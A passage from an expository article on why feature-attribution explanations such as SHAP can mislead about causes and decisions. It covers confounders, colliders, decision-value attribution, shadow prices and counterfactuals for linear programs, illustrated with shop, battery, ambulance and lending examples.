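The comparison combines two faults in the ordinary models, which credit the wrong variable and keep the number of workers at its old value when the batch size changes. The causal versions recalculate everything that depends on batch size. They also had a large advantage, because Zapata Gonzalez supplied the correct graph. On four benchmark datasets with more intricate relationships, the causal versions again did better under interventions, with errors of 104% to 109%, compared with 112% to 116% for the ordinary models. Both did worse than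 predicting zero every time, which would give an error of 100%.

The factory models had the confounder, batch size, among their inputs. Often nobody has recorded the confounder, and the predictor relies on a proxy, which is a recorded effect of the missing cause. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ice cream sales and drownings. Raising the sales figure in a model raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream sales don't cause drownings. If the data leave out the weather, the model uses sales as a proxy for it. The shop's first predictor also relied on a proxy, because visits were its only input.

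Cheng and colleagues consider proxies suitable substitutes for hidden causes when explaining a model. This is reasonable for someone checking whether the predictor has picked up a real pattern, but it doesn't help someone choosing what to change. For example, banning ice cream would not prevent drownings, even if ice cream sales predict them.

The missing variable can also lie between the feature and the outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes an algorithm that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The pattern held as long as this policy was in place. A hospital that used the forecasts to decide whom to admit could have turned away patients with asthma, whose lower risk of death came from being admitted.

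### Effects used as predictors

Even when nothing is missing from the data, a feature can mislead because it is an effect of the outcome, like the pressure gauge on the espresso machine. Zhao and Hastie imagine that a student's grade depends on hours of study:

Grade = α + β · Hours + ε

Here ε stands for everything else that affects the grade. A teacher who knows only the grades can fit a second equation to estimate how long each student worked:

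Hours = α′ + β′ · Grade + ε′

Both equations can predict well, but only the first runs from cause to effect. An extra hour of study raises the grade by β on average, but if the teacher adds a few points to the grade, the student has still studied for the same number of hours. An attribution method applied to the second equation would correctly attribute its estimate of study time entirely to the grade.

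Medical predictors often infer a disease from its effects, such as symptoms and test results. This is what a doctor wants for diagnosis, but it becomes a problem when somebody tries to change the disease by changing the test result.

### Common effects and suppressors

Adding a feature can also create a misleading association where none existed. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test, against their doctor's instructions. The reading follows the equation

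G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random noise. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and what they eat for breakfast has nothing to do with it.

Suppose two patients both have a reading of 133. The first had a carbohydrate intake of 40 at breakfast, which accounts for little of the reading, so the probability of diabetes is about 96%. The second had an intake of 80, which accounts for much more of the reading, so the probability is below 5%. A good predictor therefore lowers its estimate as carbohydrate intake rises, and high intakes have negative Shapley values. A careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

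Glucose is a collider here, meaning it has two or more causes on the path between the feature and the outcome. Two independent causes become associated once their common effect is known, because evidence for one makes the other less necessary to explain the effect. Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor. It does not predict diabetes by itself, but it helps the predictor remove irrelevant variation from the glucose reading.

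The error can reverse the sign of a real effect. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes. The predictor also receives blood glucose and average blood sugar, both of which depend on BMI and on diabetes. The Shapley formula gives a weight of one third to the comparison that uses BMI alone, where its association with the disease is positive. It gives the other two thirds to comparisons in which at least one of the blood measurements is already known, and these make the overall score for high BMI negative.

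One way to avoid this is to score every feature by itself. Martin and Haufe reject that as a general solution because features can be informative only in combination, as in the XOR predictor, where neither feature alone reveals anything about the output. Their alternative, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), keeps the combinations but changes how the other features enter the calculation. The contribution of feature Xⱼ when the features in S are already present becomes

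E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The feature under study keeps its observed value, while an intervention sets the others. In the breakfast example, do(G) cuts glucose off from both diabetes and carbohydrates. The glucose reading then no longer connects the two, so carbohydrates score 0. Glucose keeps a positive score, and knowing what the patient ate still makes that score more precise.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models. They measured how the weight of one feature changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the weight greatly, while intervening on it left the weight almost unchanged. They also predicted the level of one protein from seven others in a well-known laboratory dataset. The protein PKC by itself had a slightly positive association with the target.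 Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values were positive.

These scores still do not show what to change. Glucose gets credit although lowering the reading would not cure diabetes. A do-Shapley value would be 0 for glucose, because that method also intervenes on the feature under study. cc-Shapley also does not remove ordinary confounding. For demand in the shop's promotion week, it would give 20 to the promotion and 10 to visits. The score for visits is the average of the 20 they add when they are the only known feature and the 0 they add once somebody has set the promotion. The method also requires a causal graph and two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set, which becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

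### How often explanations match a known truth

The examples so far show that the errors can happen, but not how often. Wang and colleagues studied how often they happen using 81 simulated datasets in which they knew the equation behind the outcome. They varied the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the correlation between two of them, and the number of squared terms and interactions. For each dataset of 5,000 cases, they searched several families of models for the most accurate predictor and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

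They scored the explanations in two ways. Direction alignment is the share of small changes to a feature that move the explanation and the true outcome in the same direction. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the explanation and in the true equation, where 1 means an identical ranking. They averaged each dataset's results over its five most important features.

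Average alignment was high on both measures, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME. But alignment was much lower on some datasets. The lowest strength scores for SHAP and the lowest direction scores for LIME were about 0.5, which is close to guessing for a question with two possible answers. A researcher with real data has no true equation to compare against, so they cannot easily tell whether alignment is high or low.

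More accurate predictors gave better explanations. In a separate test with models of varying quality, each increase of five percentage points in accuracy went with an average rise of 0.104 in SHAP's direction score. But high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the SHAP rankings of the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were all within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature came first in one model and eleventh in another. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. The shop's two formulas, 20 + 0.4V and 60 + 40P, are a small example.

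Correlation between features also lowered alignment, as did squared terms and interactions. At the highest correlation setting, the two correlated features were identical, so no method could have separated them from the data alone. More careful settings for the explanation software brought only small gains. The paper contradicts itself on whether averaging explanations over the ten best models helps. The main text reports that it improved SHAP's direction scores, but the appendix reports that it made them significantly worse.

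The ten models are more useful for flagging explanations that may be wrong. When their SHAP rankings agreed, the explanation usually matched the true ranking. The correlation between agreement and strength alignment was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was much less informative about direction, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

These simulations are easier cases than most business data because they contain no hidden confounders, no features that the outcome itself affects, and only one pair of correlated features. If all ten models rely on the same proxy, they will agree with one another and still be misleading.

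### When a causal reading is justified

Under some conditions an explanation of the predictor does describe the world. Zhao and Hastie found one such case in the partial dependence plot, a common chart that shows how a predictor's average output changes with one feature or a few. For the chosen features, S, the plot shows the marginal value function from the previous section. Zhao and Hastie noticed that this has the same form as Pearl's formula for the effect of an intervention, which the drug example used with resistance as the only remaining feature. Both average over the remaining features as they occur in the whole population. If the predictor returns the true average outcome for each combination of features, the plot shows the causal effect whenever the remaining features meet Pearl's back-door criterion:

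- None of them is an effect, direct or indirect, of the features in S.
- Together they block every back-door path, which is a path between S and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into S.

Common causes produce misleading correlations through back-door paths. Including a common cause in the model blocks such a path, but including a collider, a variable caused by two others on the path, can open one. The analyst therefore needs a causal diagram to check the back-door criterion, as well as an accurate predictor.

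The shop example shows why both matter. To study the effect of visits, the owner would average over the promotion. The promotion is not an effect of visits, and it blocks the only back-door path, so the criterion holds. Yet the partial dependence plot for 20 + 0.4V rises by 0.4 units per visit, when the true effect is zero. The plot is wrong because the predictor is wrong. The predictor is accurate for every week on record, but the record has no promotion weeks with 100 visits, which could have revealed the error. The plot for 60 + 40P is correctly flat, but that predictor is equally accurate on the recorded weeks, so the owner can't use test accuracy to decide which of the two to trust.

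The first condition also often fails because many features affect other features, and the plot then leaves out indirect effects. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show what it calls natural direct effects, in which every other feature keeps the value it already had. It proposes a total dependence plot that lets the other features respond. For the formula 20 + 0.4V, the partial dependence plot for the promotion is flat, while the total dependence plot rises from 60 to 100. Both plots still describe the forecast. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) similarly estimates the causal effects of inputs on a model's output, so a method described as "causal" does not necessarily make a claim about the world.

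Zhao and Hastie applied their reading to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution affects none of the other recorded features, such as crime, house size and distance to the city centre, and that these features block all back-door paths. Plots from three kinds of model suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxide pollution until it passes a certain level, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie call their assumptions subjective judgements, and leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

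Cheng and colleagues ask for less causal knowledge, but they also answer a narrower question. They switch a feature from 0 to 1 in every record, hold the other features fixed, and average the change in the prediction. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

- the data contain all the relevant variables;
- the outcome does not affect any of the features;
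- the independences in the data match those implied by the causal graph;
- the predictor reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly.

An analyst can often check the second condition without a full diagram by asking which features came before the outcome. The breakfast example violates this condition because diabetes affects the glucose reading. The first condition is harder to check. If a hidden cause has a recorded proxy, the proxy will appear to be a cause, and so may a few other features. If a hidden cause has no recorded cause or effect, Cheng and colleagues conclude that no causal reading is possible. In their simulations, the match between true direct causes and features with non-zero averages was close to 100% with complete data, but between 69% and 86% when such causes were missing.

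The result identifies only direct causes. A feature that affects the outcome only through other recorded features gets zero, even if changing it would be the easiest way to change the outcome.

### Auditing, debugging and new hypotheses

Correlational explanations are still useful to the many users who want to know what the predictor relies on, whether or not it is a cause. The asthma rule, for example, misstated the danger of asthma, but it accurately described what the algorithm had learned, and seeing it showed people that the model could be dangerous to use. An explanation that gave the true effect of asthma instead would have hidden the fault. Similarly, the score of 20 for visits could warn an auditor that the shop's next advertising campaign will inflate its orders.

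Developers don't need a causal model of the world to test whether an explanation tool identifies what a model relies on. In Sarpong and Commey's procedure for text classifiers, researchers plant a word in the training data as a shortcut to the right answer, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the attribution method ranks the word near the top.

Explanations can also help experts choose between models. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car insurance claims, and both were 98.6% accurate. The six most influential inputs of the logistic regression all came from direct causes of the repair cost, such as damage to the car and theft. The random forest relied more on features further back in the causal chain, such as the severity of the accident. An expert who knew the direct causes would have a reason to prefer the logistic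 regression, even though the models were equally accurate.

Martin and Haufe object that suppressors undermine even the use of explanations to audit a model. An auditor who sees a negative score for carbohydrates cannot tell from the score whether the model has a fault or is sensibly correcting the glucose reading. They are right, but the score still shows that the model uses carbohydrates. To judge whether using an unexpected input is a fault, the auditor needs some causal knowledge of the subject, although usually much less than a complete causal graph.

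Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurants' survival, then estimated their effects with a causal inference method. The shop's owner could cheaply run a similar test by buying clicks in a few randomly chosen weeks, leaving the size of the order as it would have been, and comparing sales with those in the other weeks.

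## Why explaining the forecast does not explain the decision

In a promotion week, SHAP scores explain why the shop's forecast is 100 units instead of the average 80. But the optimiser orders two pallets for either forecast, so the scores explain a rise that had no effect on the order. One extra visit would push the forecast just past 100 and raise the order to three pallets.

### Decision regions

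A decision region is a set of forecasts that all lead to the same choice. For forecasts above zero, the shop has three:

| Forecast (units) | Visits | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | Up to 75 | One pallet |
| Above 50, up to 100 | 76 to 200 | Two pallets |
| Above 100 | More than 200 | Three pallets |

Raising the forecast from 60 to 100 keeps it in the middle region and does not change the number of pallets, but raising it from 100 to 104 crosses a boundary and adds a pallet.

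When the optimiser uses several forecasts at once, the regions have several dimensions. Suppose a predictor forecasts the costs of both roads in the two-road problem. One region contains every pair of forecasts in which the first road is cheaper, and the other contains every pair in which the second is cheaper. Costs of 1 and 0.8 therefore lead to the same choice as costs of 10 and 2. Liu describes the general pattern for linear programs with forecast costs. Each corner of the set of allowed decisions has its own region, and multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number never moves them out of their region. The same idea applies to programs whose decisions must be whole numbers.

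The distance from a forecast to the nearest boundary shows how easily the decision could change. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) calculates this distance from reduced costs. A reduced cost is the change in total cost from adding one unit of an option that the current solution leaves unused. With forecasts of 1 and 0.8, all the traffic takes the second road, and the reduced cost of the first is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The decision stays optimal until a reduced cost falls below zero. Moving a unit of traffic changes the two shares by +1 and −1, a step of length √2, so the distance to the boundary is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. Errors that lower the first forecast by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1 would reach the boundary, where both forecasts are 0.9.

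Zhang and colleagues use these distances to trace decisions back to the training data. They estimate how far each training record moves a forecast towards or away from a boundary, and give the harmful records less weight when they refit the predictor.

Decision regions also explain why a more accurate predictor can lead to worse decisions. The usual measure of a bad decision is regret, the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. If the forecast and the true value lie in the same region, regret is zero, however large the forecast error. Liu gives an example in which a single feature x predicts the cost of the uncertain road. Using the straight line that fits the data best means switching roads at x = 4, but the right place to switch is near x = 1. A line that fits much worse puts the switch in the right place and gives nearly optimal routes.

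Meng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty*, using German wind and solar data. They simulated a battery that charges and discharges to keep a power grid's frequency steady. A predictor trained for accuracy had a typical error of 9.73 MW, but the schedules based on its forecasts left frequency deviations 2.77% larger than with no battery. A second predictor, trained on the operating costs that resulted from its forecasts, had a larger error of 11.00 MW but reduced the deviations by 3.45%.

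### Sets of inputs that change the decision

One way to explain the decision itself is to look for inputs that would change it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define an explanation as a set of features that meets two conditions. Let C(I) be the decision for case I, and let I′(E) be the same case after the features in set E have taken chosen reference values, such as their averages. Then E explains the decision if:

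C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I)
C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ within E

The first line requires that changing the whole set of features changes the decision. The second requires the set to be irreducible, so changing only some of its features is not enough.

In the week when the shop's owner buys clicks, replacing the 210 visits with the average of 150 lowers the order from three pallets to two, so visits alone form an irreducible set. A promotion week has no such set, because the shop orders two pallets whether the features have their actual or average values. Fernández-Loría and colleagues would call two pallets the default decision. They focus on explaining departures from the default, because the usual reason for a default decision is a lack of evidence for any other decision.

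They use a short example to show how a feature can have the largest weight in a prediction but no effect on the decision. Three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each equal 1, and the reference value for each is 0. The system says yes if the following score is at least 1:

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The score is 22, and its Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. But A₃ never affects the decision. The score is at least 1 if A₁ or A₂ is 1, and 0 if both are 0, regardless of A₃. The only irreducible set is {A₁, A₂}, because either is enough for a yes.

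An obvious remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. This correctly gives A₃ a value of 0. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed two other scoring rules that give the same Shapley values and have different irreducible sets:

| Score | Shapley values for the decision | Irreducible sets |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
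| A₁A₂ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃} |

Under the first rule, both A₁ and A₂ must change to turn the yes into a no. Under the second, changing either is enough. Under the third, changing A₃ alone is enough, although its Shapley value is 0. That value is an average over the six orders in which the features can be added, and it is 0 because A₃ turns a no into a yes in two orders, turns a yes into a no in two, and makes no difference in the other two.

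In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) found the same kind of cancellation in a small regression tree. The tree returns 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it returns 3/2 if feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 if feature 2 is 0. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP score is 0, while feature 2 scores ¼. They regard this as a critical flaw in SHAP. The scores are still correct as averages, so the example is better evidence that averaging is the wrong way to find out what an output depended on.

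They distinguish the smallest sets of features whose change can alter the output from the smallest sets whose current values guarantee it. Either collection determines the other, because each guaranteeing set is a smallest set that shares at least one feature with every set that can alter the output. Under the first rule above, changing the decision requires changing both A₁ and A₂, so the current value of either one guarantees it. Under the second rule, changing either feature can change the decision, so only the two current values together guarantee it. When a feature has more than two possible values, their definition allows a change to any of them, whereas Fernández-Loría and colleagues try only the reference value.

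### A lending study

Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested their approach on 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default from 12 features, such as income, loan amount and length of credit history. A simulated lender then rejected anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 23%.

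For one rejected applicant, the researchers allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Replacing either with its average would have led to approval, so each was an irreducible set on its own. Each feature had a SHAP value of 0.5. With a stricter lender, whose threshold was 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would need both changes, but the SHAP values were still 0.5 each. Someone who had only the SHAP values could not tell whether a smaller loan would be enough for approval.

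When all 12 features could change, this applicant had 15 irreducible sets. Another applicant's most important features were the same according to SHAP, but that applicant had only six sets. The only set they shared was a loan amount that was too large.

These explanations depend heavily on the reference values. The second applicant had asked for $28,000, which was $16,122 above the average loan, and had an income $9,065 below average. The researchers also compared each feature with the value they would expect for a similar applicant whom the system would approve. Against those values, the loan was only $123 too large, while the income was $32,568 too low. Income became the only irreducible set, so the loan amount was no longer part of any explanation. Both answers are correct, since each describes real changes to the input that would reverse the decision. But a lender could choose the reference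 values that give the more convenient reason, so the explanation should include them.

The method also works when a decision depends on more than one predictor. In another of their studies, a simulated charity multiplied each household's predicted probability of donating by its predicted donation size, and sent letters to the top 5%. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP score in the model that predicted donation size, yet this feature was in all six irreducible sets for the decision to send a letter. Explaining the two predictions separately would have been a poor guide to the charity's decision.

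### Decision-Value Attribution

Irreducible sets identify the inputs that would change a decision but do not measure whether the change would be an improvement. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, propose scores that do this in the units of the optimiser's objective, such as dollars. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the forecast in its value function with the value of the resulting decision:

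v(S) = U(g(ŷ_S); ỹ) − U(g(ŷ_∅); ỹ)

Here ŷ_S is the forecast when only the features in S are known. Marginal averaging fills in the others, so ŷ_∅ is the average forecast. The optimiser, g, turns each forecast into a decision, and U is what the decision is worth if the uncertain quantity turns out to be ỹ. The features' scores add up to the gain or loss from using the full forecast instead of the average one. A feature that never moves the forecast across a boundary between decisions scores zero.

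The score has two versions, which use different values for ỹ. Pre-DVA sets ỹ to the model's full forecast, so it measures how useful a feature would be if that forecast were right. Post-DVA sets ỹ to the actual outcome.

The two can have opposite signs. In the week with the bought clicks, the average forecast of 80 would lead to an order of two pallets, and the full forecast of 104 leads to three. Suppose each unit the shop runs short costs it $20, and each unsold unit costs $1. The promotion field never affects the forecast, so visits get the whole difference between the two orders:

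| Demand used for ỹ | Cost of two pallets | Cost of three pallets | Score of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104, the forecast (pre-DVA) | $80 | $46 | +$34 |
| 60, the actual demand (post-DVA) | $40 | $90 | −$50 |

The visit count led the shop to order 50 units that nobody bought, although according to the forecast it kept the shop from running out of stock. In a promotion week, both versions give the visit count a score of zero, because the shop orders two pallets with or without it.

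Exact scores take more computation than SHAP because each set of features requires another run of the optimiser. With eight features, each case needs 256 runs. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues found that sampling 16 orderings of the features took about a third of the time and still identified the most important feature in 96% of trials.

### Batteries and ambulances

The researchers applied the method to two pipelines. For each pipeline, they trained 25 predictors with different settings. In the first, a predictor uses eight weather and calendar features to forecast the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Southern California. An optimiser then schedules a battery to charge when power is cheap and discharge when it is expensive. In the second, a predictor forecasts the next hour's emergency calls in 45 zones of Manhattan, and an optimiser chooses where to station ambulances so that they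 can reach as much of the predicted demand as possible.

To compare the rankings from different explanation methods, the researchers started from the average forecast and added features in order of importance, recording how quickly the value of the decision improved. A higher score means the most useful features came earlier. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Battery | Ambulances |
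|---|---|---|
| Post-DVA | 0.631 (0.508–0.744) | 0.801 (0.750–0.845) |
| SHAP on the forecast | 0.475 (0.375–0.578) | 0.656 (0.557–0.749) |
| Removing one feature at a time and measuring decision value | 0.599 (0.490–0.699) | 0.675 (0.567–0.765) |

Post-DVA ranked features better than SHAP in both pipelines, but the test favours post-DVA because the test measures decision value, as post-DVA does. For the battery, removing one feature at a time did almost as well, so most of the improvement over SHAP there seems to come from looking at decisions instead of forecasts, rather than from the Shapley averaging. The comparison used only 30 cases, and the intervals for the battery are wide.

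Comparing pre-DVA with post-DVA was more informative. In 44.3% of the battery cases, average wind speed had a positive score under the model's own forecast but a negative score under the real prices. The next highest rate was 29.7%, for the day of the week.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues then tested whether acting on such findings would help. Using one year of data, they looked for influential features with reliably negative post-DVA scores. For each predictor, they picked the feature whose removal improved decisions most in that year, and replaced it with its average in a later 101-day period. They found a feature to remove in 23 of the 25 predictors, and in 22 of them it was wind speed. Removing it improved the battery's results for 21 of the 23, with an average gain of $1.63 per megawatt-hour. For comparison, the full predictors had fallen short of a schedule based on perfect price forecasts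 by an average of $10.86.

SAGE is a method that applies Shapley values to a predictor's error. Removing the feature chosen with SAGE produced more accurate forecasts than removing the one chosen with post-DVA, but the resulting decisions were worth $1.10 less on average.

The result is encouraging, but 21 out of 23 is weaker evidence than it seems because the 23 tests were not independent. All the predictors learned from the same data and were tested on the same 101 days, from late January to early May 2026. If wind speed happened to be unhelpful during that period, removing it would have improved the results for nearly every predictor. Removing the chosen features also made the forecasts more accurate on average, so at least part of the harm came from ordinary forecast error, which can also be found without explaining the decision.

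The ambulance study shows that the importance of the forecast can depend heavily on the optimiser's settings. The researchers varied the number of stations (3, 5 or 8) and the distance an ambulance could cover (1, 2 or 3 km). With three stations and a radius of 2 km, the chosen locations hardly ever changed, whichever features the predictor received. The same three places were best for almost any likely pattern of calls, even though they left more than a quarter of the demand uncovered. A SHAP chart for that setting would still rank the features by their contribution to each hour's forecast, but those features had little effect on where the ambulances went. The features also hardly mattered with a radius of 3 km, in that case because the ambulances could reach nearly everyone.

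At smaller radii the forecast did affect the locations, often for the worse. The full predictor frequently switched between locations that were almost equally good under its forecast but quite different under the actual demand. A simpler policy based on each zone's past average for that hour did as well or better on new data.

Meng and colleagues use a method that needs less computation for their grid battery. They multiply each feature's effect on the forecast by the forecast's effect on operating cost. The second effect is hard to measure because a tiny change in the forecast usually leaves the decisions unchanged, so they shift the forecast randomly many times, run the optimiser on each version and average the results. To check the method, they changed the forecast by equal amounts in hours it ranked high and hours it ranked low, then solved the scheduling problem again. The changes in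 high-ranked hours affected the actual cost 2.84 times as much as those in low-ranked hours.

### What these scores establish about causes

Decision-Value Attribution changes inputs and reruns the pipeline, so its claims about the software are causal. If wind speed has a negative score for one day, supplying that day's wind speed instead of typical values made the schedule worse, on average over the orders in which the features can be added.

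Post-DVA uses the actual outcome to value decisions that nobody carried out, so it needs one assumption about the world, namely that those decisions would not have changed the outcome. For the battery, this means assuming that prices would have been the same under a different schedule. That is reasonable for one battery in a large market, but doubtful for a company that owned most of the batteries in California.

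Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues write that their method "does not imply causality" and that a negative score does not prove that a particular change will improve future results. The score describes past cases, and the relationship between weather and prices may change. A negative score also does not identify the cause of the harm, which affects what to do about it. The weather data came from Los Angeles airport, which stood in for the whole region, so the wind readings may have been a poor measure of the wind elsewhere. Alternatively, the predictors may have learned a pattern that held only in the training years. Better weather data would help in the first case and retraining in the second.

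The test on the later 101 days is therefore stronger evidence than the scores, because the researchers made a specific change and measured its effect on new data. The test supports replacing wind speed with its average in those trained predictors. The researchers did not retrain the predictors without wind speed, as an engineer might do next, and they leave open whether such gains would last after retraining.

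Decision-value scores from past cases can also hide a weakness. The shop's usual forecasts of 60 and 100, and their average, all lead to an order of two pallets, so visits would score zero in every week on record. An owner who relied on those scores might conclude that the visit count was harmless, and would learn otherwise only after buying clicks. SHAP would at least have shown that the forecast depended on visits.

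## Costs and constraints as causes of the optimiser's choice

Suppose the shop switches to a lorry that holds two pallets instead of three. In the week with the bought clicks, the forecast is still 104 units, but the optimiser now orders two pallets. The lorry explains why the order is not three, because a larger lorry would raise the order to three, while a higher forecast would leave it at two. The forecast explains why the order is not one, because a forecast of 50 or less would lower the order to one.

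Methods that score features never mention the lorry. Its capacity goes straight to the optimiser, along with the known costs and the other limits.

### The solver as a structural equation

Zečević, Busch and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Structure and Causality in Linear Programs*, describe a linear program as a structural causal model. The costs c and the constraint numbers A and b are causes, the solution s is their effect, and the solver is the function that connects them. In simplified form:

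s = f(c, A, b)

In most causal studies, researchers have to estimate this function, but here the owner already has it as software and can rerun it with a different cost or limit.

In their experiments, Zečević and colleagues try to recover the structure from data alone rather than using the solver in this way. The data are usually 1,000 examples of parameters paired with their solutions or with a label for whether a plan was feasible. An algorithm then looks for the set of weighted arrows, with no cycles, that best fits the data. Because it fits correlations, its arrows don't necessarily point from cause to effect. In one experiment they describe the feasibility label as "controlling" the limits, although the limits help to determine feasibility. The algorithm also linked parts of the solution to each other, because using more of one option usually means using less of another. These parts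 don't cause each other, since one run of the solver produces them all.

Their largest example was a household energy system with more than 35,000 constraints. Electricity demand correlated with every output, but the algorithm missed a link they expected between solar panel capacity and battery capacity. They acknowledge that their experiments investigated only correlations.

When researchers draw a parameter at random, its correlation with the solution reflects an effect, because only the random draw determined the parameter's value. A correlation in a company's records may not reflect an effect, because a single event, such as a rise in fuel prices, can change many costs at once.

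### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A constraint binds when the solution uses everything the constraint allows. To see what this reveals about causes, suppose the shop orders x₁ boxes of tea and x₂ boxes of coffee, and can order fractions of a box. Tea earns $3 a box and coffee $2. The lorry holds 100 boxes, and the predictor forecasts that customers will want 60 boxes of tea and 80 of coffee:

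maximise 3x₁ + 2x₂
subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, x₁ ≤ 60, x₂ ≤ 80, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0

Tea earns more than coffee, so the best order is 60 boxes of tea and 40 of coffee, which fills the lorry and makes a profit of $260. The lorry's capacity and the tea forecast limit this order, but the coffee forecast doesn't, because the order contains 40 fewer boxes of coffee than forecast.

A constraint's shadow price is the change in the best objective value for each unit by which the limit moves, with everything else fixed.

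| Limit raised by one | New order | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry, 100 to 101 | 60 tea, 41 coffee | $2 |
| Tea forecast, 60 to 61 | 61 tea, 39 coffee | $1 |
| Coffee forecast, 80 to 81 | 60 tea, 40 coffee | $0 |

An extra box of tea adds only $1 because it takes the place of a box of coffee. Solvers usually report such figures, called "dual values", along with the solution.

A shadow price is a narrow causal claim about the program. The price of $2 per lorry space holds only while the lorry has room for between 60 and 140 boxes. Adding 60 spaces would raise profit by $80 rather than $120, because the shop has no use for more than 140. The claim also doesn't extend to the world outside the program. Raising the tea forecast by one adds $1 to the profit in the software, but it doesn't make customers buy more tea. Higle and Wallace point out that the numbers in practical linear programs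 are often rough approximations of quantities that are hard to estimate.

The figure the software reports can itself be wrong. If the lorry holds exactly 140 boxes, the best order is 60 of tea and 80 of coffee, and all three limits bind. An extra space is then worth nothing, but losing one costs $2. Lorry space therefore has no single shadow price, and a solver may report $0 or $2 depending on how it reached the solution. This is called degeneracy, which means that more constraints bind than are needed to fix the solution. Aucamp and Steinberg showed in 1982 that dual values need not be shadow prices under degeneracy, and warned that major commercial packages could mislead their users. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (1997) also describes problems with the output of standard software, and Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, notes that real problems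 are often degenerate.

A binding constraint may have no effect on the decision. In the same example, removing the 140-box limit would leave the order at 60 and 80.

Shadow prices are of little use when the shop can order only whole pallets. Space for another half pallet would not change its order, but space for another whole pallet would raise the order from two to three.

### Changes that would make another decision optimal

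Sensitivity analysis usually measures how far a parameter can move before the solution changes. Someone who has lost out from a decision is more likely to ask what would have led to the one they wanted. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) defines three kinds of answer. Each involves finding the smallest change to the linear program's parameters, rather than to a predictor's features. The user specifies which parameters may change and within what ranges, which decisions count as wanted, and how to measure the size of a change.

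- A weak counterfactual makes at least one optimal solution a wanted one.
- A strong counterfactual makes every optimal solution a wanted one.
- A relative counterfactual makes some wanted solution feasible at a cost of no more than α times the original optimal cost. The user chooses α.

The two-road problem shows the difference. The fixed-cost road costs 1 and the uncertain road is forecast to cost 1.3, so all the traffic takes the fixed-cost road. Suppose someone wants all the traffic on the uncertain road.

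| Counterfactual | Forecast needed | Reduction from 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 or less | 0.3 |
| Strong | Below 1 | More than 0.3 |
| Relative, α = 1.1 | 1.1 or less | 0.2 |

If the uncertain road's forecast cost is exactly 1, the roads tie and the solver may choose either. Any forecast below 1 makes it choose the uncertain road, but there is no smallest such reduction, because a value closer to 1 always exists. At 1.1 the solver still chooses the fixed-cost road. The relative counterfactual means only that a planner who accepted a cost 10% above the original could use the uncertain road.

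Kurtz and colleagues demonstrate all three on a simplified food-aid problem. The program buys the cheapest basket that meets requirements for energy, protein and fat. It buys 1,750 grams of wheat from the first supplier and nothing from the second. The second supplier asks what price changes would lead the program to buy at least 100 grams of her beans and 250 grams of her rice.

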